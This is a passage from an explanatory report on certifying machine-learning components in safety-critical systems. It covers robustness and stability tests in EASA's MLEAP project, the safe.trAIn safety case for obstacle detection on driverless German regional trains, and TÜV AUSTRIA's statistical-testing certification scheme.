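The consortium looked briefly at conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers can choose how often, on average, the set should contain the right answer, for example 95% of the time. An inspector using the dent detector could use these sets to see when a prediction is uncertain. But the consortium did not establish how to turn the method into a guarantee about generalisation.

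### Stability tests on craters, heartbeats and dents

Numalis tried EASA's stability objectives on simpler examples before moving to the aircraft applications. One was a network that detects craters in small grey images from the Rosetta space mission, trained on about 1,000 images. To test the stability of the training procedure (LM-11), the consortium removed progressively more of these images and retrained the network each time. Accuracy varied by up to 20 percentage points. It fell sharply when about 10% of the images had been removed and recovered at 12%. The images whose removal lowered accuracy mostly showed craters from directly above, while those whose removal restored it showed them at an angle, so the balance between the two views seems to have mattered.

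A network that classifies heartbeats had up to 50,000 training examples per class, but removing one example from each class could still shift its test accuracy by about ten points. The consortium couldn't tell whether the data or the training procedure was responsible. Random starting values could also have contributed if they differed between runs. An applicant would have to separate these causes before using such a test as evidence. The test also requires hundreds of training runs, which take a lot of computation for a large model.

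To assess the stability of the trained model (LM-12), the consortium tried to prove that small changes to the crater images could not alter the network's answer. It used abstract interpretation with shapes more precise than intervals. The more precise of two versions proved stability for 1,212 of 1,312 images when every pixel could change by 1, but for only 157 when every pixel could change by 2.

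The remaining images are undecided. The consortium did not attack them to look for real counterexamples, leaving that to future work. Without that search, the drop from 92% to 12% is weak evidence of how fragile the network is.

The proofs could allow larger changes to each pixel when fewer pixels could change. Radiation in space can leave a bright line across an image. The consortium let the pixels on such a line take any value from black to white and proved that the network's answer stayed the same for about half of the images. This result is more relevant to the mission than one for a uniform change of 1 or 2, because radiation can affect the camera in this way. However, the proofs cover only particular lines, and radiation can strike anywhere. They succeeded for 68% of the images in one class and 25% in the other, which suggested to the consortium that the network had not learned one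 class properly.

The consortium found that formal methods scale only locally. The ranges widen as more inputs change, as the changes get larger and as the network gets deeper, so a proof usually works only around a chosen image, and often for only part of it. For a small version of the YOLO object detector, with changes limited to 1–15% of the picture, the analysis took 15 to 75 minutes per image. At that speed, a thousand images would take 10 to 52 days on one machine.

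To make the analysis of the aircraft damage detector faster, the consortium replaced a function inside the network with one that is easier to bound, and then retrained the network. On a small test set, average precision rose from 52% to 80% for dents visible in ambient light, but fell from 67% to 15% for dents that need an LED lamp. A proof about the new network would not apply to the old one, and the new one would be a poor choice for inspections with a lamp. The retraining may have caused part of the difference, but an assessor should still ask whether the network that a provider verified is the one it intends to sell.

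Besides its use in certification, formal analysis can help find labelling errors. Some of the heartbeat recordings with unstable classifications turned out to have the wrong labels, so engineers could use instability to decide which labels to check first.

The consortium relied mainly on ordinary tests to assess robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). Blur and brightness changes greatly reduced the detector's performance on dents in ambient light and had a smaller effect on dents lit by a lamp. Changing the speed of the speech recordings was not enough to judge the transcriber's robustness, which would also require tests with other disturbances.

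### Which method suits which property

Galibert and colleagues rated the three families of methods on each property. Two of the properties, bias and variance, describe the training procedure. Bias is how far the average model it produces is from the right answers, and variance is how much the models differ when the training data change. Relevance and reachability mean the same as in the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

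| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of training | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained or installed model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, but gives limited confidence |
| Bias and variance | Suitable | Poorly suited | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in rare or extreme cases | Suitable | Together with statistical tests | Only for particular catastrophic scenarios |
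| Relevance | Unsuitable | Together with expert assessment | By expert judgement |
| Reachability | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Use on large systems | By sampling | Locally | Needs people |

Much of the table is plausible. Training is too large a computation for today's proof tools, so only repeated training runs can show how stable it is.

The column on empirical methods has the weakest support, because the consortium left these methods out of its experiments in favour of ones that scale better. The full report is also inconsistent about them, since it counts benchmarking as empirical but rates it positively for every property, including reachability and the stability of training. Providers should therefore not treat the table as conclusive about field trials or expert review.

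No method in the table is suitable in every row, which is the main reason the consortium recommends combining them. For the damage detector, a developer could measure performance on a sparse sample of thousands of photographs from across the ODD, prove stability for all inputs close to a few hundred of them, and have inspectors review the cases where the measurements and proofs disagree.

But the consortium offers no rule for combining the results. If a detector finds 96% of dents in a sample and is proven robust to small changes in 300 photographs, nobody can calculate from this how likely it is to miss the next dent. A certifier would have to judge whether the two results together are enough, and two certifiers might disagree.

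### The remaining five per cent

A detector that reaches its 95% target still makes errors, and Galibert and colleagues ask how those errors are distributed and how the wider system would deal with them. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 dents, and a mechanic then inspects the same aircraft. If the missed dents are scattered at random and the mechanic finds 90% of them, five remain. But if all 50 are in deep shadow, where the mechanic finds only 20%, then 40 remain, even though the detector's accuracy is the same.

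The real detector's errors don't appear to be random, since it does worse without a lamp and sometimes mistakes shadows for dents. A certifier would therefore want a breakdown of errors by lighting, position and size, and evidence that the mechanic doesn't have trouble with the same dents. The full report recommends explaining even a 1% error margin to experts, because some critical uses can't tolerate that much error.

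The choice of metric can hide such errors. The consortium tested a newer detector on 13 lightning strikes. Its precision was 98.9%, so nearly all its alarms were correct, but it found only five of the strikes. The consortium said this achieved the application's objective, although it acknowledged that the model missed many strikes. An airline would surely disagree, since the system's purpose is to find damage. The 95% target allowed this interpretation because it didn't specify whether it applied to the share of alarms that were correct or the share of damage that was found.

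The other two applications have similar problems. The word error rate treats all words equally, so getting "good" wrong in "good morning" counts as much as getting one digit of an altitude wrong. In ACAS Xu, the comparison with the table can be too strict. If an intruder approaches head-on, turning left and turning right may both be safe, but the test counts either turn as an error if the table lists the other.

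To close this gap, the consortium proposes a six-step development process that starts from the requirements of the whole system. Developers use these requirements to set targets for the model, check the data before training, and test the model against the same targets. If it fails, they go back and change the data or the design. Under this process, Airbus would have had to decide early what its 95% meant, but it would still have had to choose the number itself.

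### What EASA took from the project

EASA used preliminary results from the project's interim report of May 2023 to improve Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, according to its project page. When the final report appeared a year later, EASA (2024) announced that the findings would support its rulemaking on AI and its part in writing ED-324, the planned industry standard.

At the July 2024 conference, EASA accepted most of the negative results. It said that the tested methods had not produced satisfactory generalisation bounds and that ensuring generalisation, which it regards as key to enabling more safety-critical systems, remained a challenge. It considered formal methods usable for assessing the stability of trained models, but only up to a certain scale. It considered statistical methods the most straightforward, though they need much preparation and work poorly when a system has many inputs.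 Empirical methods would still have to be considered case by case.

EASA planned to add the consortium's methods to its list of anticipated means of compliance, with guidance on which methods suit which kinds of data. It also intended to clarify LM-11, the objective on the stability of training, and to consider using relevance, which the ISO/IEC series includes but the Concept Paper did not. It welcomed the six-step process, but still had to confirm that the process could cover all the learning assurance objectives.

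EASA wanted further research mainly on data quality and generalisation. After the project, the maker of a speech transcriber still had no accepted way to show that the recordings cover everything a controller might say, and no informative generalisation bound for a network of that size. The maker could test the transcriber on recordings from airports, microphones and speakers not used in training, which is how the consortium found the error rate of 91%.

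## Driverless regional trains in Germany: a safety case for obstacle detection

The MLEAP consortium recommended combining several kinds of evidence but had no rule for doing so. Rail engineers combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. From January 2022 to March 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train that has to detect people and obstacles on the track.

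Germany's economics ministry funded the work, and RailTarget, a rail news site, put the total budget at about €23 million. Siemens AG led the consortium. Its subsidiary Siemens Mobility led the work on the train's architecture and built much of the test system. The research partners included universities in Düsseldorf and Magdeburg and two Fraunhofer institutes. One of the institutes, Fraunhofer IKS, says it led the development of the safety case. Three inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, acted as assessors.

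### Why rail rules offer no accepted route

*Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) counts more than 80 driverless metro lines in 48 cities. But metros run in closed surroundings, whereas people can walk onto a regional line and trees can fall across it. Today the driver has to watch for these dangers. The project covered two parts of this task: detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the passengers.

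*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), TÜV Rheinland's final report, explains why such a system is hard to approve. For the train as a whole, existing rules still apply, including an EU regulation on risk assessment and EN 50129, the standard on safety cases. The difficulty is EN 50716, the European standard for rail software. Rail standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (the strictest), and EN 50716 marks machine learning as "not recommended" for all four.

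A company may still use machine learning if it gives a justification specific to the application. But a neural network would also fail many of the standard's requirements for development activities and documents. There is no agreed set of measures that is sufficient for a given SIL, so the company has to prove case by case that its measures are effective.

*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a search through more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. Most were backed by too little experience to support a clear recommendation for any safety integrity level (SIL). The AI Act does not directly fill this gap because it leaves trains, like aircraft, to their own sector's rules.

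### A target of one miss in a hundred

The partners used the human driver as their benchmark. Hinzen's 1993 study of human error on the railway puts a driver's probability of error at 1%, and the project's own risk analysis arrived at the same limit for the train, which corresponds to SIL 2. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so a failure rate per hour would mostly describe how the system copes with empty track. The partners instead limited the probability of failure on demand, meaning when an obstacle is actually there:

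    recall = obstacles detected / obstacles present
    probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall ≤ 0.01

In 1,000 encounters, the system may miss at most ten obstacles. Article 15 and EASA's guidance contain no comparable number.

The formula does not specify whether to count encounters or images. A camera takes many pictures of the same person during one approach, so a few random misses hardly matter. But if the misses cluster in poor light, as the aircraft dent detector's seemed to, the system may not detect the person at all. The safety target concerns encounters, so testers would have to count those. They would need about 300, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

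### From a known weakness to a requirement

At the top of the safety case is the claim that the obstacle detection is safe enough for its use. The partners kept the structure that EN 50129 prescribes for the whole system and added separate arguments for the components that use machine learning. They built these arguments with a method that Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe in four steps:

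1. List the known weaknesses of machine learning that could affect the system's safety. The method calls them concerns, and safe.trAIn listed 22.
2. Split each concern into goals specific to the product.
3. Turn each goal into a requirement that is either met or not met.
4. Apply a method that produces the evidence. If the system misses the requirement, correct it and measure again.

Concerns arise at every stage, from collecting data to running the train:

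| Part of the argument | Concern | What developers must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inaccurate labels | A person has reviewed more than x% of the labels | Inspection report |
| Model | Poor design choices | At least n independent experts approve the reasons | Documented review |
| Model | Lack of robustness | Performance reaches a threshold in every listed condition | Tests on altered images |
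| Hardware | Computing problems on board | The network runs fast enough on the train's computer | Test on that computer |
| Operation | Data drift | A monitor notices when performance falls | None produced in the project |

### The robustness branch in full

The track detector is a network that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track. The train needs this information to distinguish a person standing on its own track from one safely beside it. Schnitzer and colleagues split the robustness concern for this detector into three goals.

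The first task is to justify leaving out adversarial attacks. The project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways must approve this reasoning. The choice is defensible because someone who wants to harm a train has simpler means. A provider directly subject to Article 15 would find it harder to defend, because the article names adversarial examples.

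The second goal is robustness in the conditions that the operational design domain (ODD) lists. There are six groups: sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Real pictures of all these conditions are scarce, so developers alter existing ones, for example by changing brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. They then measure the overlap between the marked track and the true track, called intersection over union (IoU):

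    IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area
    mean IoU under condition i ≥ vᵢ, for every condition i

Suppose the track covers 2,000 pixels of a foggy image and the detector marks 1,900 pixels as track, of which 1,800 are correct. The two areas together cover 2,100 pixels, so the IoU is 1,800/2,100, or about 0.86. If the threshold for fog is 0.80 and the average over all foggy images is also 0.86, the detector passes for fog. It must also pass for every other condition, so good results in rain cannot make up for bad ones in fog.

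The third goal is to look for unlisted changes that make the detector fail. Developers collect the resulting images and set a threshold for those as well.

The numbers in this example are invented, because Schnitzer and colleagues leave every threshold as a symbol. They want a team of experts to set each one according to how likely and how severe the condition is. They do not derive the thresholds from the 1% target, and they warn that a fixed limit for one component can create a false sense of confidence.

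A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, so the distant track matters most. But because of perspective, the share of track pixels beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance on straight, level ground. If the nearest visible track is 10 metres ahead, everything beyond 300 metres makes up about 0.1% of the track's pixels. A detector that missed all of it could still score 0.999. A useful requirement would therefore need a separate threshold for distant track.

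Artificial fog in the altered images may not affect a network the way real fog does. The method treats this as a separate concern and requires the network to perform about equally well on real and artificial images, with similar internal activity on both. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the project could not show that this concern was resolved. They nevertheless count robustness among the concerns for which adequate methods exist. Robustness results obtained with artificial weather depend on the unproven claim that the weather is realistic.

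### Several sensors as evidence

The safety case relies on several detectors; a single one would probably struggle to reach the 1% target. The design combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also combines machine learning detectors with conventional ones. The person detectors include a large image network and a much simpler three-layer one, whose decisions engineers can explain more easily. Software merges the results and tracks each object over time, so that repeated sightings increase confidence.

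The merging rule can favour safety or punctuality. Suppose two independent channels each miss 5% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 2% of the cases without one:

| The train reacts if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Both channels report an obstacle | 9.75% | 0.04% |

The first rule meets the target but stops the train far more often when there is no obstacle. Meller and colleagues combine the two rules to balance detection against false alarms.

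The figure of 0.25% holds only if the channels fail independently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a separate analysis of driverless freight trains, also relies on independence between redundant channels to reduce the probability of a missed obstacle. But fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. If it hides three obstacles in every hundred from both, the system misses at least 3%, however the software merges the results. Different types of sensor are less likely to fail together, but a certifier would need a count of the obstacles that all channels missed.

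### What the tests showed

Test runs on working railway lines are difficult and expensive, so the partners built a "virtual test field", software that feeds recorded or computer-generated sensor data to the detectors and calculates the results. Siemens Mobility recorded the real data at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a vehicle with sensors approached dummies of people and cars. BIT Technology Solutions, another partner, generated the computer-generated data. The engineers described each scenario first in words, then as ranges of values taken from the ODD, and finally as a specific test case.

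Meller and colleagues used recall and precision to evaluate the whole system, but their report does not give the values, so readers cannot tell how close the system came to the 1% target or how much the second sensor helped. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres.

The partners also automated part of the safety case. When developers change the model, software repeats the tests and updates the affected evidence. This partly answers Lanzi and colleagues' objection that evidence loses its value after approval, but people still have to do the reviews and judge some of the results.

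### What the assessors accepted

The TÜV companies assessed the concept of the safety case because there was no finished product to approve. Meller and colleagues report that the companies found the approach plausible and traceable, but had reservations because the system was a prototype.

TÜV NORD is more critical in its own summary. It considers the procedure suitable in principle, but says that developers must carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places, above all in proving that their safety measures work as claimed. The evidence was less mature than is normal for conventional software. Nobody had examined whether the development tools were suitable, which matters more for machine learning because the training tools produce the system's behaviour and their errors are harder to find. TÜV NORD also expects assessors of such systems to rely less on checking compliance with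 rules and more on individual expert judgement.

The assessors had little time. Röhrig reports that missing test data delayed the project and that the final safety case was ready only near the end, even after a three-month extension. TÜV Rheinland had also led the work on the safety case's requirements before helping to assess the result. This overlap is reasonable in a research project, but a real approval would need an assessor more independent of the design.

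### Can a tidy argument hide weak evidence?

Critics of safety cases worry that a clear structure makes weak evidence look convincing. For example, under the requirement that a person review more than x% of the labels, a developer can set x at 1 or at 50, and a diagram of the argument will show a completed box either way. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that resolving every concern does not yield an estimate of the probability of harm, and that something may get lost when developers split a general concern into goals. Zeller and Schnitzer add that a published safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system became huge even for very restricted conditions of use, and that it is still unclear whether that case is complete.

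Defenders reply that the structure shows an assessor exactly which evidence is missing. Safe.trAIn supports them on this point. Zeller and Schnitzer went through all 22 concerns and named suitable methods for 17. They dismissed one as irrelevant, on the grounds that human beings will not change much during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

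- the gap between artificial and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- uncertainty in the network's outputs
- changes in the data after the train enters service

These gaps weaken other parts of the argument. The safety case relies on monitoring during operation, but the partners had no proven way to recognise situations that the training data did not cover. The architecture also passes uncertainty estimates from the sensors to the final decision, but Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address whether it had sufficiently reduced the different kinds of uncertainty. An assessor who saw only a list of successful tests might not have noticed either problem.

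The reply is more convincing for missing evidence than for weak evidence. A blank box is easy to see, but judging a completed one requires the threshold, the reason for choosing it and the measured result. TÜV NORD's main criticism concerns completed boxes, because it was that the effectiveness of the measures needed better proof. Publishing the thresholds and results alongside the structure would let outsiders check the completed boxes too.

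### After the project

VDE's *Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (2026) lists two specifications for the rail industry among the project's results. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in rail applications, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 sets out how to describe an operational design domain (ODD) for rail. They should make it easier for a manufacturer and an assessor to agree on what a condition such as "heavy rain" means, but neither is a harmonised standard or sets an acceptance level for robustness. Siemens Mobility also contributed the general architecture to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research programme, which accepted it as a reference.

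In November 2025, *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* reported that driverless operation was still not widespread on main lines, and named only the mining company Rio Tinto, in Australia, as an exception. It recommended adding sensors that detect when a train has hit or run over something. These could limit the consequences of a missed obstacle but not prevent the collision.

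Siemens Mobility is also taking part in AutomatedTrain, a project on trains that drive themselves out of sidings before service and back afterwards. It reuses safe.trAIn's work on the ODD, but its obstacle detection uses no AI, which avoids the conflict with EN 50716. Meller and colleagues consider conventional technology insufficient for detecting obstacles on the open line, so the same solution would probably not work for a regional train in passenger service.

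## Certification by statistical testing: the TÜV AUSTRIA scheme

The safe.trAIn partners built a safety case with a place for every threshold but did not set most of them. The inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA runs a voluntary scheme, Trusted AI, that is not tied to one industry. The company asks its customers to derive each threshold from the risk and then show by random testing that the system meets it.

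### From a low-risk catalogue to a second edition

TÜV AUSTRIA began work on the scheme in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first audit catalogue. The catalogue covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only the lower two of four "criticality levels". That excluded level 2, where a failure can cause limited injuries that heal, and level 3, where someone could die, so a driverless train would not have qualified.

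The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research company, joined in 2022 and a year later founded the joint venture TRUSTIFAI with TÜV AUSTRIA. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's slides *Trusted AI* (2023), the catalogue then had about 300 requirements, but the criteria for high-risk systems were still in preparation. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's second edition, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. TÜV AUSTRIA still certifies only supervised learning, according to the scheme's web page, *Solution*. Auditors read the documentation, interview the developers and inspect the data and the model before TÜV AUSTRIA issues a certificate.

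### Domain, minimum performance and test

The scheme is based on functional trustworthiness, a term Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) use in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* for the measurable quality of the learned function itself. They rank this quality above safeguards such as logging and human oversight. Establishing it takes three steps.

The provider first defines the application domain so that a tester can draw random samples from it. The definition describes where and how people will use the system, what its inputs must look like, and how to draw a sample. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. A system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80% if the tester draws parts at random from production, but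 50% if the tester draws equal numbers of each colour. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a buyer who does not know how the tester drew the sample.

Two people may read the written definition differently. The scheme's standard for such disputes is how an "average informed user" would understand the text, much as courts in product liability cases ask what an average consumer would expect. This leaves room for argument, but at least the argument is about a specific text.

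Next, the provider uses a risk analysis to set minimum performance requirements. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 parts a year and 1,000 of them have scratches. Packers notice 90% of the scratched parts that the system misses, and the customer tolerates an average of one scratched part a year. The system may then miss ten of the 1,000 scratched parts, so the highest acceptable miss rate is 1%.

The last step is a statistical test on newly drawn parts. The tester assumes that the system is not good enough and calculates how likely the observed result would then be. In an example by Schweighofer and colleagues, the required accuracy is 90%, and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck at the usual limit of 5%. If the system gets 188 of 200 cases right, the observed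 accuracy is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

### How many tests are enough

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs an n large enough that:

    (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.01, the smallest such n is 299. For small p, a good approximation is n = 3/p.

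| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees a failure and then continues to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

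For the scratch detector, all 299 tests must be on scratched parts, because the requirement concerns missed scratches. Only one part in 100 has a scratch, so the tester would have to draw about 30,000 parts from production. If the miss rate has to be below 1% for red parts alone, and scratches are equally common on both colours, the tester needs about 150,000 parts, which is more than the factory makes in a year. Collecting scratched parts directly would take less work, but if workers pick out the ones they notice, the sample will lack the faint scratches that the system is most likely to miss.

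Good systems also often fail a small test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. Even a system with a rate of 0.1% would fail about one time in four. A provider that wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore needs either a much better system than required or a larger test that allows some failures.

Aviation requires catastrophic events to be limited to on the order of one per billion flight hours. A computer running a thousand tests per second could complete 3 billion tests in about five weeks. The main obstacle is obtaining 3 billion independent, correctly labelled photographs, which would take 95 years at one per second. Random testing alone therefore cannot show that a camera system has such a low failure rate.

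### What breaks independence

The arithmetic assumes that each test case is a separate random draw. Suppose a tester takes 300 photographs of foggy road signs on 30 drives, ten per drive, and the traffic sign classifier reads them all correctly. If the ten photographs from a drive always succeed or fail together, because they share the same fog and camera, the tester has only 30 independent tests. These show that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, whereas 300 independent tests would show that it is below 1%.

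The test cases must also be independent of the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues cite an early version of a pneumonia detector whose developers used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, and the network could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the developers later kept all of each patient's images in the same set, the network's measured performance fell.

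Information about the test data can also reach the model through its developers. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the sample only after training has finished. They reject fixed test sets for certification because developers would eventually tune their products to them. This is a problem for the public repository of benchmarks that Tamponi and colleagues propose. It could explain how to collect foggy photographs, but a certifier could not safely rely on photographs that every provider has already seen.

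Even a perfect sample represents only the domain it came from. For example, testing the MLEAP project's speech model on more recordings from Airbus would not have shown how badly it did on recordings from elsewhere.

### What auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors keep meeting violations of these assumptions. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical findings, without saying how common each one is:

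- **Data leakage.** Developers put images from one video sequence into both the training and the test data, or they selected features and normalised the data before splitting them.
- **Poorly defined domains.** A provider trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended to sell it across Europe. Others imitated operating conditions with image filters and never collected real examples.
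- **Tests that prove little.** The test set was too small, or developers reported accuracy alone when the type of error mattered.
- **Missing drift controls.** Operators failed to notice that the inputs, or the relationship between inputs and correct answers, had changed.

Bias is another frequent problem. TÜV AUSTRIA gives a typical example from health care, in which the training set contained only light skin tones. If the test set also lacks darker skin tones, the accuracy figure will not reveal the problem. A random sample of all future patients would include people with darker skin, but perhaps too few to affect the average, so the provider would need to set a separate minimum accuracy for each group.

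Most of these errors make a system look better than it is, and a certifier who received only the final score would miss them. This supports the scheme's practice of auditing the development as well as the result. In 2023 Nessler and colleagues wrote that trustworthy and careless systems differ "exclusively" in how precisely the domain was defined and whether the system was tested on it. The 2025 white paper, which all three co-wrote, calls it an illusion that performance tests alone are sufficient.

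### Unfamiliar inputs and attacks

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance when conditions depart from the application domain. Performance in fog therefore counts towards ordinary accuracy if the provider included fog in the domain, and towards robustness otherwise. A provider could get a better accuracy figure by excluding fog, but would then have to handle it as an unfamiliar input. The scheme requires providers to describe such situations, collect examples of each, measure how reliably the system recognises them, and provide a fallback.

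Nessler and colleagues concede that random sampling cannot measure the risk of deliberate attacks. The auditors therefore ask the provider to identify possible attacks, choose a sensible measure of how far an attacker can alter an input, and examine which defences are feasible. The audit also requires testing the model with current attack algorithms. If the provider has added a defence, the test must show how much it helps.

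Schweighofer and colleagues leave fuller coverage of data poisoning and privacy attacks to future work. Article 15 lists both kinds of attack, so a certificate would not by itself establish compliance with the article's cybersecurity paragraph.

### Changes after certification

Under the 2021 catalogue, even a small update to a certified model required at least a follow-up audit. This is stricter than the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications. The current scheme adds a monitoring audit every year and recertification after three years.

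Schweighofer and colleagues explain why repeating the test after each update is not enough. Suppose a provider retrains a model ten times, and every version has a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each version has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%.

They propose dividing the 5% among the planned versions in advance. For example, a provider might assign half to the first version and a quarter to each of two updates. To show a failure rate below 1%, the first version then needs 368 tests without a failure instead of 299. If it passes, its share carries over and the first update needs 327. If it fails, its share is lost and the update needs 437. Each failed attempt therefore makes the next test larger, which removes the incentive to keep trying until a version passes.

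Schweighofer and colleagues recommend similar corrections when a single version has to meet several requirements. That seems stricter than necessary if the system must pass every test, because a system that fails to meet one requirement still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. The correction is essential only when passing one of several attempts is enough.

Between audits, operators often can't measure accuracy directly because nobody has labelled the new data. They can instead compare the new inputs with the old ones, using a known result:

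    |new error rate − old error rate| ≤ distance between old and new inputs

The distance is a number between 0 and 1. If 5% of inputs are of a new kind that never occurred before, the distance is 0.05, and a system with a failure rate of 1% could fail in almost 6% of cases. The result holds only while the correct answer for each input stays the same. If the customer starts rejecting scratches that it used to accept, the error rate can rise even though the photographs look the same as before. The distance is also hard to estimate for images, so engineers usually compress each image into a few features and compare those.

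### Random samples or worst cases

Nessler and colleagues compare random testing to clinical trials. Doctors accept a drug because it worked in a randomised study, even if nobody can derive its effect from chemistry. Similarly, a random test works on a network of any size, includes the effects of real cameras and real weather, and doesn't require a formula for what a scratch looks like. It also estimates how often the system will fail in use, which is the most useful figure for a buyer.

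Supporters of formal proof and worst-case testing are concerned with failures that an average hides. The traffic sign classifiers did well on test photographs, but proof tools usually found a small change that produced a wrong answer. Both results are correct, but a driver in ordinary traffic would care mostly about how the classifiers did on the photographs, while someone worried about sabotage would care about the small changes that fool them.

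Random sampling gives better evidence than proof when nobody is choosing inputs to cause harm, the domain is stable, and a failure rate of perhaps one in 10,000 is acceptable, as with the scratch detector. Proof is better when an attacker can choose the input or the tolerable failure rate is too low to test, provided that engineers can state the requirement as a formula and the network is small enough. The collision avoidance networks for drones are small enough, and their requirements can be stated as formulas. Winter and colleagues went too far in 2021 when they called mathematical proof of correctness impossible, and Nessler and colleagues later allowed for special cases with an explicit formal specification.

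A tester can also combine the two kinds of evidence by drawing photographs at random and having a tool try to prove local robustness around each one. If the network classifies all of 299 such photographs correctly and the tool succeeds every time, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the same would hold for more than 99% of photographs in the domain. This partly answers the MLEAP consortium's problem of combining proofs with measurements. Present networks are far from that result, though. For one of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks, only 66% of photographs met both conditions.

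Neither approach is enough for a camera system whose failures would be catastrophic and must be extremely rare. Engineers can have two channels look for the same obstacles and show with 30,000 tests each that neither misses more than one in 10,000. If the channels fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle at most once in 100 million, which would take 300 million tests to show directly. The engineers would also need evidence that the channels fail independently, as with the driverless train's sensors.

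### What the certificate is worth

Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and is not the notified-body assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems. A certificate means that a system meets TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue, and it gives no presumption of conformity. They expect the approach to meet the coming standards. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from September, presents the scheme as an independent certification that companies can already use.

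TÜV AUSTRIA has audited several systems in production, but it does not name any certificate holders in its public descriptions of the scheme. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* describes the 2021 white paper as a reference point for auditors, but the detailed catalogue was available only on request that year. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how demanding the audits are or how many systems fail.

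The company also has an interest in the outcome. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) advertises workshops on AI development, gap analyses and preparation for certification under its own scheme. Helping customers find gaps early is useful, but a certifier that has advised on a product may find it harder to reject that product. TÜV AUSTRIA staff also helped write the 2023 paper that called for mandatory statistical testing, which the company sells. The mathematics is sound, but the choice of domain and threshold needs an assessor with no stake in the result.

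Since 2021, France's LNE, one of the MLEAP partners, has offered a certificate for the processes an organisation uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems, rather than for a particular model. This certificate can remain valid when the company retrains a model, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA's generally does not. But a company with good procedures can still release a fragile classifier. LNE's approach is closer to the AI Act's quality management requirement, while TÜV AUSTRIA's is closer to Article 15.

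TÜV AUSTRIA has made this difference a selling point. Its chief executive, Stefan Haas, said in Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023) that the catalogue was the only scheme so far to certify the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. Michael Weberberger, who now runs TRUSTIFAI, argues in TÜV AUSTRIA's *Ein Viertel KI* (2026) that governance and compliance matter but that real assurance requires measurable safety.

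### Requirements for the audit itself

Buyers also need a way to judge whether an audit scheme is complete. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the 74 studies they reviewed and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and 41 requirements had strong support. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th, on external components and suppliers. This requirement matters for a provider that builds on someone else's model, because a supplier's update can change the product's behaviour even when the provider has changed nothing.

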